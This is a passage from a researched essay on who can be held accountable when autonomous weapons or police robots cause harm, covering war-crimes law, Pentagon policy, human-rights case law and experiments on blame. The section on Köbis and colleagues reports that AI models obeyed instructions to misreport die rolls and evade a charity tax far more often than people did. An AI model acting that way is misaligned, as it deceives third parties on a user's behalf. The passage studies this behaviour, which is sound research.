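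Understood in this way, Sparrow's principle applies as much to a remotely piloted drone or a squad of masked officers as to an autonomous machine, if nobody outside can learn who sent them. It does not require armies to publish every name, since a court or an inspector could question a commander whose identity the public never learns. But it does give the people who deploy such machines a duty, and pointing out that someone in the chain was in command does not meet it.

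## What the laws of war and policing require

Sparrow's principle is a moral claim that no treaty states in that form, but several areas of law address the same problem. Criminal law punishes commanders for what their forces do, international law makes states liable for the conduct of their armies, and human rights law requires police forces to investigate serious violence by their officers. The drafters of these rules had soldiers and police officers in mind, and some of the rules fit robots much better than others.

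### The elements of command responsibility

On 7 December 1945 an American military commission in Manila sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities that Japanese troops had committed in the Philippines. The charge alleged only that he had failed to control his men, not that he had ordered the atrocities. Yamashita replied that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had not known of the crimes. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to free him, holding that the law of war obliges a commander to take the appropriate measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the Americans had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's command and were now condemning him for losing control of it.

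Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, partly meets Murphy's objection by requiring some degree of fault. To convict a military commander, prosecutors must prove four things:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction.
2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
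3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation.
4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

For civilian superiors, such as a minister in charge of police, the second element is harder to prove. The superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

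Suppose a colonel guards a border fence with armed patrol robots. A captain on her staff writes the target rule, under which anyone carrying a long metal object within fifty metres of the fence after dark counts as hostile. One night a robot kills two farmers carrying irrigation pipes.

The Court can try only human beings, so the robot cannot be the subordinate who committed the crime. The captain could be, but if he honestly believed that his rule would catch only armed infiltrators, he probably lacked the state of mind that a war crime requires. If so, the colonel cannot be guilty of failing to prevent a crime, because nobody committed one. This problem seldom arises with human troops, because a soldier who shoots two farmers he knows to be harmless has committed a crime whatever his superiors intended. If a robot replaces the soldier, there may be no crime for which the colonel can be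 held liable.

It is also hard to show that the colonel had the required knowledge. Under Article 28 it matters whether she should have known that her *forces* were about to commit crimes, and a test report warning her that the robots sometimes mistake tools for weapons would be evidence only of a machine's error rate. The case against her is stronger if the robots had already shot a farmer, she had heard about it, and the captain had left his rule unchanged, because he would then be acting with knowledge of the danger. If the robots transmit a record of every shot, it would also be hard for her to plead, as Yamashita did, that she was cut off from events.

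The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. In one respect the colonel has more control than any commander of human troops, because she can switch all the robots off at once. But once a robot has detected a target, it may fire before anyone can react, so a court would have to look mainly at what she did beforehand. How much it would expect of her is uncertain. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, of crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate from another country. The defence could make a similar argument for an officer who runs a patrol from a distant control room. The colonel cannot punish a robot by court-martial, and although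 she can report the deaths to military prosecutors, she may be unable to tell them whom to suspect.

None of this matters if the colonel or the captain deliberately used the robot to kill the farmers, because he would then be directly guilty of murder, just as if he had used a rifle. Command responsibility holds superiors liable for standing by while others committed crimes, and it is least useful when the immediate cause of death is a machine following a badly written rule.

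### Intent, knowledge and risk

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) writes that accidents involving an autonomous weapon system fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people who developed and used the system had neither intent nor knowledge.

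It is hard to decide what a commander knows when errors are rare but regular. Suppose tests show that a patrol robot mistakes an unarmed person for an armed one once in two hundred encounters, and the colonel's robots meet a thousand unarmed people a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a month is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent, and she should expect five. Under the Rome Statute, a person knows of a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, so a prosecutor could argue that the colonel knew civilians would be shot. Her lawyers would reply that she never directed an attack *against* civilians, since she wanted the robots to spare them. The crime of causing excessive harm fits her conduct better, because five deaths a month far outweigh the benefit of guarding a fence. But that crime concerns a particular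 attack, and each shooting on its own might look like an honest mistake.

A court could close much of this gap by treating recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, as enough for guilt, but judges disagree about whether it is. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, while judges at the International Criminal Court have tended to read their own statute more narrowly. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, expect autonomous weapons to reopen this dispute. They point to two other weaknesses in the law. The war crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition, and failing to take precautions before an attack breaches the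 laws of war but is not a crime. An officer who sends out a robot without reading its test results may therefore break the law without committing a crime.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons pose a special accountability problem. If a human soldier kills a civilian by mistake, the law treats the death as an accident of war, and nobody goes to prison. He thinks accountability gaps for autonomous weapons should worry us only if they are larger than those that already exist for human soldiers. He also expects machines to be more accurate, because they lack fear, anger and some of the biases that distort human judgement.

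Bo accepts that a gap already exists and that human soldiers make bad decisions, but she objects to the comparison. Armies mostly use AI in combination with people, so a wrongful strike is likely to result from a series of linked errors, some human and some not. Programmers set the basic parameters, other workers label the training data, and an analyst acts on the system's recommendation. She cites the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, which help to produce lists of targets, as examples of software that shapes decisions formally made by people. States have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be, or even on how to measure accuracy. For example, a system might recognise nearly every tank but also mistake too many tractors for tanks.

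Bo argues persuasively that it is hard to say whether machines err less than soldiers when both contribute to the same errors. That does not fully answer Heller, because human armies have always made linked errors too, and courts have seldom convicted anyone for them. Bo herself concludes that the main pillars of criminal responsibility for war crimes need rethinking, which amounts to conceding that the present law leaves many of these deaths unpunished.

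### When only the state is liable

A state can be liable for the farmers' deaths even if no individual is guilty of anything. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Anything soldiers do in their official capacity is attributable to the state, even if it exceeds or contradicts their orders. No one has to prove that a particular person was to blame unless the obligation itself depends on intent or negligence. The robot's legal status makes no difference, because the state is responsible for the actions of the people who bought it, programmed it and sent it out.

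Criminal law exists to punish, so it requires an identified defendant with a guilty mind. Under the law of state responsibility, which exists to put right breaches between states, an injured state can claim an apology or compensation without knowing who wrote the target rule. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

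Two limits weaken this safeguard. Bo and colleagues note that an unintended death may not be a breach, since the laws of war tolerate some mistakes and some civilian casualties. The claim also normally belongs to another state, so the farmers' families would have to persuade their own government to pursue it. If they are citizens of the state that runs the robots, no other government will usually have a claim to bring on their behalf. Even when a government does pursue a claim, it could settle without anyone naming the captain.

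### Tracing a violation back to people

Bo and colleagues divide the task of tracing a violation into discerning that it happened, scrutinising it and attributing it to someone. They give four reasons why this will be hard with autonomous weapons. States disagree about what the laws of war require of the people who work with these weapons, so investigators lack an agreed standard. The weapons' unpredictability makes it harder to tell a breach from an accident. Many people help develop and use the weapons, and it is often unclear which legal duties fall on the commander and which on a developer or a purchasing official. AI systems may also be too opaque for an investigator to reconstruct what went wrong.

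On the last point they also see an opportunity, because digital logs and audits could help trace particular conduct to the people involved in a decision. They add that the practical effects on investigations are "not well understood", and they could hardly have claimed more in 2022. An investigator will be able to see from a log that the robot fired because of the fifty-metre rule, but will be able to see who wrote the rule only if the army designed the system to keep that information.

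They therefore recommend that states work out "who should do what, when and where" before deploying such weapons, and tell one another how they investigate incidents. They also recommend that states identify technical features that would make it easier or harder to trace responsibility to human beings, which might help to decide which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. This last proposal comes closest to Sparrow's principle, because a state that adopted it could reject even an accurate weapon if responsibility for its use could not be traced to a person.

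### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean a person must approve each attack.

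The directive does identify a few people to question about an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries of defense (for policy and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

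Most robotic patrols fall outside these rules because the directive does not apply to unarmed machines. Some armed systems are also exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base by shooting at incoming drones or missiles, and systems that use non-lethal force against objects. Officials must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption. A robot that chose human targets along a fence would normally need the full review.

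An outsider therefore knows which offices must have approved the colonel's robots but cannot easily check that they did. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Little had changed three years later, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming". The directive's traceability standard does not give outsiders a check either, because it requires methods and data that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, and those personnel work for the department. A provision reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills, as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would amend the federal code on the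 armed forces to require notification of waivers of the directive's requirements.

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. One stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority for a lawful purpose. This definition limits the chain to individuals, so a machine cannot be part of it. But the definition does not require a record of who those individuals are, so a properly designated chain could still be kept entirely secret.

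Much of what the memorandum says about the chain of command concerns suppliers. It instructs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The background is a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. A supplier that can secretly switch off a weapon would be a hidden member of the chain of command. The memorandum's requirement protects commanders from such a supplier, but it doesn't help anyone outside the government see who the commanders are.

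The memorandum also makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable "at every level of command" for respecting civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. That would matter if the military used patrol robots inside the United States, but it does not help a farmer at a foreign border. A closing clause also states that the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court. In Bovens's terms, it names the people who must answer but gives the person harmed no forum that can question them.

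Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a hurried revision would weaken testing and human judgement. He asked for answers by 26 June on what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to analysing civilian harm. Other critics have focused on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the directive's terms because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. That change would bring many more people into the review, including those whose work ends well before anyone fires.

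The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December no updated directive appeared to have been published, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had missed the deadline or had issued a directive without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military had already withheld one unclassified document that year, an April revision of its doctrine on choosing targets. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since monitoring is a kind of involvement, but a person who monitors a particular strike has not ordered it.

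The chain of command is also changing. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts together under a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027. A single commander would give Congress an obvious person to summon. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that such a command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the officials in charge have written, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The command's powers would then rest on internal delegations, and an outsider might struggle to establish who had given which authority to whom.

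### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another requires states to operate such weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control", a phrase the negotiators kept in their later draft text.

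The idea behind the Geneva phrase dates back at least to the Hague Regulations of 1907, which gave militias the rights of lawful fighters only if they had a commander responsible for his subordinates and wore a distinctive emblem recognisable at a distance. The law of war has thus long linked responsible command with visible identity, but the emblem shows only which side a fighter belongs to, not his name or his commander's. The Geneva phrase likewise requires a human chain of command but does not require that anyone outside the army be able to trace it. Bo and colleagues observe that it is still unclear what a responsible chain looks like when the weapon is autonomous.

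Before a review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed. According to an Associated Press report carried by the Florida station WFTV, states settled on a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States.

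States that oppose a new treaty have a serious case. All the states in the Geneva talks agree that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws place duties on people and states, who cannot escape them by handing the task to a machine. Many states already carry out legal reviews of new weapons. A treaty would also need to define autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that states have not agreed on a definition. If Heller is right about accuracy, a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

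The weakness of this position is its assumption that the law is sufficient because it applies. States that accept the same rules still disagree about how much human involvement those rules require, and a court can hardly convict a commander of breaching an unsettled standard. A treaty could settle the standard, but it would not by itself make commanders easier to identify.

### The duty to identify and investigate in Europe

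Human rights law, which governs police in peacetime, is stricter about identifying officers. In *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered complaints from two supporters who had attended a football match in Munich in December 2007. One said a riot officer had hit him on the head with a truncheon, and the other said an officer had pepper-sprayed him in the face. The officers wore visored helmets with a squad number on the back, but no names or personal numbers. Prosecutors closed the case because they could not identify the officers.

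The Court could not establish that the assaults had happened as the men described, so it did not find Germany responsible for ill-treatment. But it found that Germany had failed in its separate duty to investigate. The Court held that when a state deploys officers whose faces are hidden, they should display a distinctive mark, such as a warrant number, which keeps them anonymous to the public but lets investigators find and question them. If they have no such mark, the state must investigate particularly thoroughly. The German investigators had not done so. Among other failings, they had relied on excerpts from the police's own video without securing the original recordings.

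The Court does not appear to have applied this rule to a robot yet, but its reasoning carries over fairly well. A robot hides its operator more completely than a visor hides an officer. The obvious equivalent of a warrant number would be a large number painted on the robot's side, which would let a witness report which machine had knocked her down. Unlike a warrant number, it would not identify a person, so the force would also need a reliable record of who was operating the robot at that moment and who had set the rules it was following. A login shared by a whole shift, as in the number-plate case, would do little more than identify the group, like a squad number on a helmet.

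The duty to compensate for concealment would matter even more if a force chose to send a machine that hides the people behind it. The force would have to preserve the original video, not just an edited clip, along with the control signals and the machine's settings at the time, and obtain whatever the vendor holds. The investigation must also be capable of identifying those responsible, and people independent of those under suspicion must conduct it, so a control room's review of its own logs would not be enough.

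In an earlier judgment, *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the Court extended such an inquiry to the officials behind an operation. British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, believing they were about to detonate a car bomb. The suspects were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. By ten votes to nine, the Court held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. It found fault with the planning and control of the operation, in which officials had passed on guesses as if they were certainties, but not with the soldiers, who had honestly believed what their superiors told them. Setting a low match threshold has a similar effect, because officers then receive doubtful matches as alerts. Under *McCann*, judges could examine the choice of threshold as well as the conduct of an officer who drew a gun because of an alert.

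These duties cover only part of what patrol robots do. The duty to investigate arises most clearly after a death or a credible claim of serious ill-treatment. Someone a robot has only followed and filmed can complain of interference with her private life, but she cannot count on the same kind of inquiry into who sent the robot.

### Suing an American police force

In the United States, victims usually bring a civil claim under section 1983, a federal law of 1871. It allows them to sue any "person" who, acting under state or local authority, deprives them of a constitutional right or causes someone else to do so. A robot is not a person in this sense, so the victim must find a human being or a city to sue. The victim must also show that what happened violated the Constitution.

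An accident involving a patrol robot may not count as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police "seize" a person only when they stop him by means that they intentionally apply. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if an empty police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, that is probably a tort but not a Fourth Amendment violation. A patrol robot that runs someone over because of a faulty sensor looks much like the empty car. Brower died when he crashed into a roadblock that police had set up to stop him, and the Court treated that as a seizure. A robot that blocks a suspect's path because someone programmed it to do so is closer to the roadblock.

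Individual officers can then plead qualified immunity, and their superiors are not automatically liable for the officers' actions. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that each official is liable only for his or her own misconduct, so there is no civil equivalent of Article 28 that would make a chief liable for misconduct he or she merely should have known about.

Cities have no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a claimant must show that an official city policy or custom caused the violation. It is not enough that the city employed the wrongdoer. A single decision can count as policy if the official who made it had final authority over the matter. A failure to train staff can also count if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights.

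This rule suits some of the standing orders behind a robot. If a police chief with final authority approves a policy of stopping drivers at gunpoint because of an unchecked alert, the policy is the city's own act, and the claimant need not prove which officer first raised a gun. The rule works badly for orders given by more junior staff. The systems administrator in the number-plate case accepted the vendor's low threshold on his own initiative. He probably lacks final authority, so his choice is not city policy unless his superiors adopted it or knowingly ignored the danger. He could plead immunity himself, and the driver does not know that he exists, so the driver may be unable to hold either him or the city liable.

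A claim can also fail because the claimant does not know whom to sue. A claimant may begin by suing an unnamed "John Doe" and use the court's powers to identify him. But the time limit continues to run, and most federal appeals courts do not let a claimant substitute the real name after it has expired, because they do not count ignorance of a defendant's identity as a mistake about it. If a force takes two years to reveal who was operating a robot, it may be too late to sue that person.

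Section 1983 does not cover federal agents, and the Supreme Court has left almost no way to sue them personally for constitutional violations. The victim can instead sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the government is immune for "discretionary" functions, roughly those that involve policy judgements. A robot's route, threshold and target rule may look like protected policy judgements, so the orders that best support a claim against a city may be the hardest to challenge when a federal agency gives them.

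In 2017, FBI agents in Atlanta broke into the wrong house and held a family at gunpoint. The agent in charge blamed his personal satellite navigation device, which he later threw away, so nobody could check his account. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived the family's claim and told the appeals court to reconsider whether the discretionary-function exception applied. The family knew whom to question, but if a vendor's software had chosen the address, they might first have had to find out who had configured it.

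### California's laws on masked officers

In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in response to raids by masked immigration agents. The No Secret Police Act bars most local and federal officers from covering their faces on duty, with exceptions such as undercover work and protective equipment. Under the act, an officer who wilfully breaks the ban and commits a wrong such as assault or false imprisonment loses immunity and owes at least $10,000. The No Vigilantes Act requires officers out of uniform to display their agency and either a name or a badge number during enforcement, with some exceptions.

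The federal government sued in November 2025, arguing that a state may not regulate federal agents. On 9 February 2026 Christina Snyder, a federal judge in Los Angeles, blocked the mask ban as it applied to federal agents, on the narrow ground that it discriminated against them because the legislature had exempted California's state police. She declined to block the identification requirement. Both rulings were preliminary, and later orders on appeal may have changed either one. They leave open how far a state can make federal agents identify themselves, but they suggest that a rule is more likely to survive in court if it treats every force alike.

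The penalty in the mask law is a useful model for robots because it discourages concealment. An officer who hides his face loses protection he would otherwise have, and a legislature could attach the same consequence to a force that cannot say who was operating its machine. As they stand, though, both laws regulate what officers wear. A remote operator who shouts orders at a passer-by through a robot's loudspeaker from an office, with his face bare and his badge on his shirt, complies with both.

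## Experiments on blame and delegation

Laws against masks are based on the belief that officers behave worse when nobody can identify them. People often similarly assume that someone will order a robot to do what he would not do himself or ask of another person. Psychologists and economists have tested this, mostly by letting volunteers cheat for small sums or give one another electric shocks.

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a task that differ in one way, so any difference in behaviour between the groups is due to that change or to chance. Many studies of blame use a vignette, a short invented story in which researchers change one detail, such as whether the pilot is a human or a machine. Neither method reproduces a police control room or an army headquarters, where people have training, careers to protect and colleagues who will remember what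 they did. An experiment can show that a certain kind of instruction encourages dishonesty, but not how many police chiefs would give in to the temptation.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Someone who claimed a six every time earned 60 cents.

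The first study split 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the rolls directly, and the other three instructed a simple program to report for them. The table shows how many people in each group were honest and, for each kind of instruction, gives a similar, invented order to a patrol robot.

| How participants gave instructions | Honest participants | A similar order to a patrol robot |
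|---|---|---|
| Gave none, and reported the rolls themselves | About 95% | None, because an officer patrols in person |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% | "Send an alert if anyone stands by the cash machine for ten minutes" |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% | "Learn from the stops we made last year" |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | "Reduce theft in the shopping centre" |

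Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out how to lie and can tell himself that he never asked it to. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when participants wrote explicit rules, but it did. In a second study of 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, while people in the other three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, whichever kind of instruction they had to give, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

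The honesty rate of 15 per cent is very close to what random choice would produce. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accurate end as honest, so a participant who chose at random would have counted as a cheat about 86 per cent of the time. They obtained similar results when they changed the labels on the dial and when they measured the size of the false reports, so vague goals probably do encourage cheating. But a vague goal also offers more ways to be slightly dishonest, and the experiment does not fully separate that effect from the wish to avoid spelling out a lie.

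If the result carries over to policing, it matters how a force writes its standing orders. If a chief tells a robot to reduce theft, it may learn to follow teenagers without her ever deciding that it should. To have it follow teenagers under an explicit rule, she would have to write the rule down. She might hesitate to do that, and a court could read the rule if she did.

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions requested cheating, and participants requested no more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned money for following them, and to four AI models. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, about 40 per cent of the people complied. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied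 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time.

In a further study, participants declared income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 61 per cent of the machines obeyed, compared with 26 per cent of the people. About 35 per cent of both defied the instruction completely by declaring everything, but 39 per cent of the people declared part of the income, compared with 4 per cent of the machines. An officer who thinks an order excessive can likewise carry it out half-heartedly, and his superiors may never learn that he softened it. A force that replaces him with a machine could lose that moderating influence even if he would never have refused the order openly.

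All four models date from before 2025, so later models may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, which the researchers added to the end of each participant's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well, especially with the newer models tested.

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die, and no superior questioned them afterwards. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. They did not test whether people cheat less when they know somebody will read their instructions, which is the question that matters most for a police force deciding what to record.

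### Ordering a shock

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar studies people who give and receive orders to hurt someone. In the first experiment in *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock. In one condition she decided for herself and earned five cents for each shock. In the other she obeyed the commander, and both of them earned the five cents.

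Agents acting freely gave an average of 29 shocks in 60 rounds, while commanders ordered nearly 32. In a second experiment, with 33 women, the difference went the other way: free agents gave 36 shocks and commanders ordered 31. The two results give no good reason to believe that people are generally crueller when someone else presses the key.

The participants' sense of responsibility changed much more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they acted freely as agents but at only 41 per cent when they followed orders. Commanders rated theirs at 82 per cent. At least in these ratings, responsibility passed up the chain of command, roughly as it is supposed to in law.

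Caspar and colleagues doubted these ratings because commanders know they are supposed to feel responsible, so they also used an indirect measure. People tend to underestimate the interval between a voluntary action and its effect, and psychologists use this to estimate the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused something. Agents estimated the delay between pressing the key and hearing a tone at 437 milliseconds when they acted freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders gave almost the same estimate when they issued the orders (477) as when they only watched (475), so by this measure, giving the orders did not noticeably increase their feeling of having caused the shock.

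The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the effect may depend on movement, since agents moved a finger and commanders only spoke. A judgement about milliseconds is also not a direct measure of guilt. The effect may help explain why giving orders can feel easy, but it doesn't make a commander any less responsible for what she chose.

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, added a robot. In two studies, 40 and 48 participants sent orders to an agent in another room and watched the victim's hand twitch on a video feed. Sometimes they chose freely, and the agent was either a human or a mechanical device that pressed a button. At other times they had to pass on the experimenter's orders to a human agent.

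Free commanders ordered about 24 shocks in 60 rounds in the first study and between 22 and 23 in the second, whether a person or the robot delivered them. They did not feel less responsible when they used the robot. Their responsibility ratings were almost equal in the first study (82 per cent with the robot and 81 with the human) and clearly higher with the robot in the second (86 per cent against 76). One likely reason is that commanders can share responsibility with a human agent but not with a button-pressing device.

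Participants who only passed on orders rated their responsibility at about 56 per cent in both studies. Most relayed the experimenter's instructions, but ten in each study quietly refused some of the orders to give a shock. Removing intermediaries from a hierarchy also removes these refusals.

These results seem to conflict with those of Köbis and colleagues, whose participants behaved worse when a machine acted for them, perhaps because the machines differed. Caspar's robot only pressed the button that the participant had chosen, and the participant saw the result within seconds. In the Köbis experiments, participants cheated most when they could give the machine a vague goal and let it fill in the details. The vagueness of the order may therefore tempt people more than the machine itself. Researchers could test this by letting commanders control the shocks with a dial marked "earn more"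 and "hurt less". They could also study people who pass on someone else's orders to a robot, as a dispatcher does when sending out a patrol drone on a sergeant's instructions. Caspar and colleagues did not include this condition.

### Whom observers blame

In other experiments, bystanders judge the people and machines involved. For three surveys reported in *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues described a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to launch or cancel the strike. About 72 per cent of respondents were willing to judge the AI morally, but only 51 per cent were willing to judge the drone. Among those willing to judge, more than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead, whether the decision fell to the human, the AI or the drone. Malle and Scheutz reviewed such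 research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021) and likewise concluded that people hold human and artificial agents to the same norms.

Respondents blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they made no comparable distinction when blaming the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people picture the pilot within a chain of command, so a launch with his superiors' approval seems justified and a cancellation looks like defiance. People are less inclined to picture a machine that way. If that is right, putting a machine at the end of the chain could make the commanders above it less visible to the public, even when nobody hides them.

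Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into a vignette. A General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions." Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

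In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in all three countries thought the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or a machine had carried it out. The main finding is that they were quite willing to hold the machine, EMEX2, morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it. Hardly any philosopher on either side of the debate over responsibility gaps would blame the machine itself.

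This does not mean that the public would excuse any commander who used a machine. Participants read that General Smith ordered an attack on a factory and that the aircraft made its own decisions, so their answers follow partly from that premise. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a philosophical paper on robot errors with no experiment of its own, cites a study by Furlough and colleagues that varied this premise. People blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner when the researchers described it as autonomous, but only about as much as they blamed circumstances when the researchers described it as not autonomous. A police force that calls its patrol car "autonomous" may therefore attract less blame than one that describes the same car as following a preset route. However, another experiment the paper cites found that people assigned more responsibility to partners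 that seemed to have less agency.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, report a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. They measured blame by punishment, which may be a more serious test than a rating on a seven-point scale, but they note in the published version that people may punish for reasons unrelated to morality. They conclude that the availability of machines could give decision-makers a stronger incentive to delegate morally sensitive tasks.

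Other studies suggest otherwise. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found no support for the worry that developers and users will escape blame if the public directs its anger at an AI system. People who blamed the system also blamed its developers more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), which studied cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine, found that people blamed a machine driver less than a human one for failing to intervene. That result fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the idea of a machine that absorbs everyone's blame.

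These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Suppose that a severe respondent gives both an AI system and its developer a blame score of six out of seven, while a lenient one gives both a score of two. The respondent who blames the machine more also blames the developer more, but this doesn't show how either would have scored the developer if a human employee had caused the harm. Kneer and Christen changed the culprit and compared the answers, so their result bears more directly on what happens when a force replaces an officer with a robot. The car study concerns a supervisor who might have stopped an accident, whereas General Smith was not watching the aircraft. Observers could excuse a distant commander and still blame the operator at the controls without contradicting themselves.

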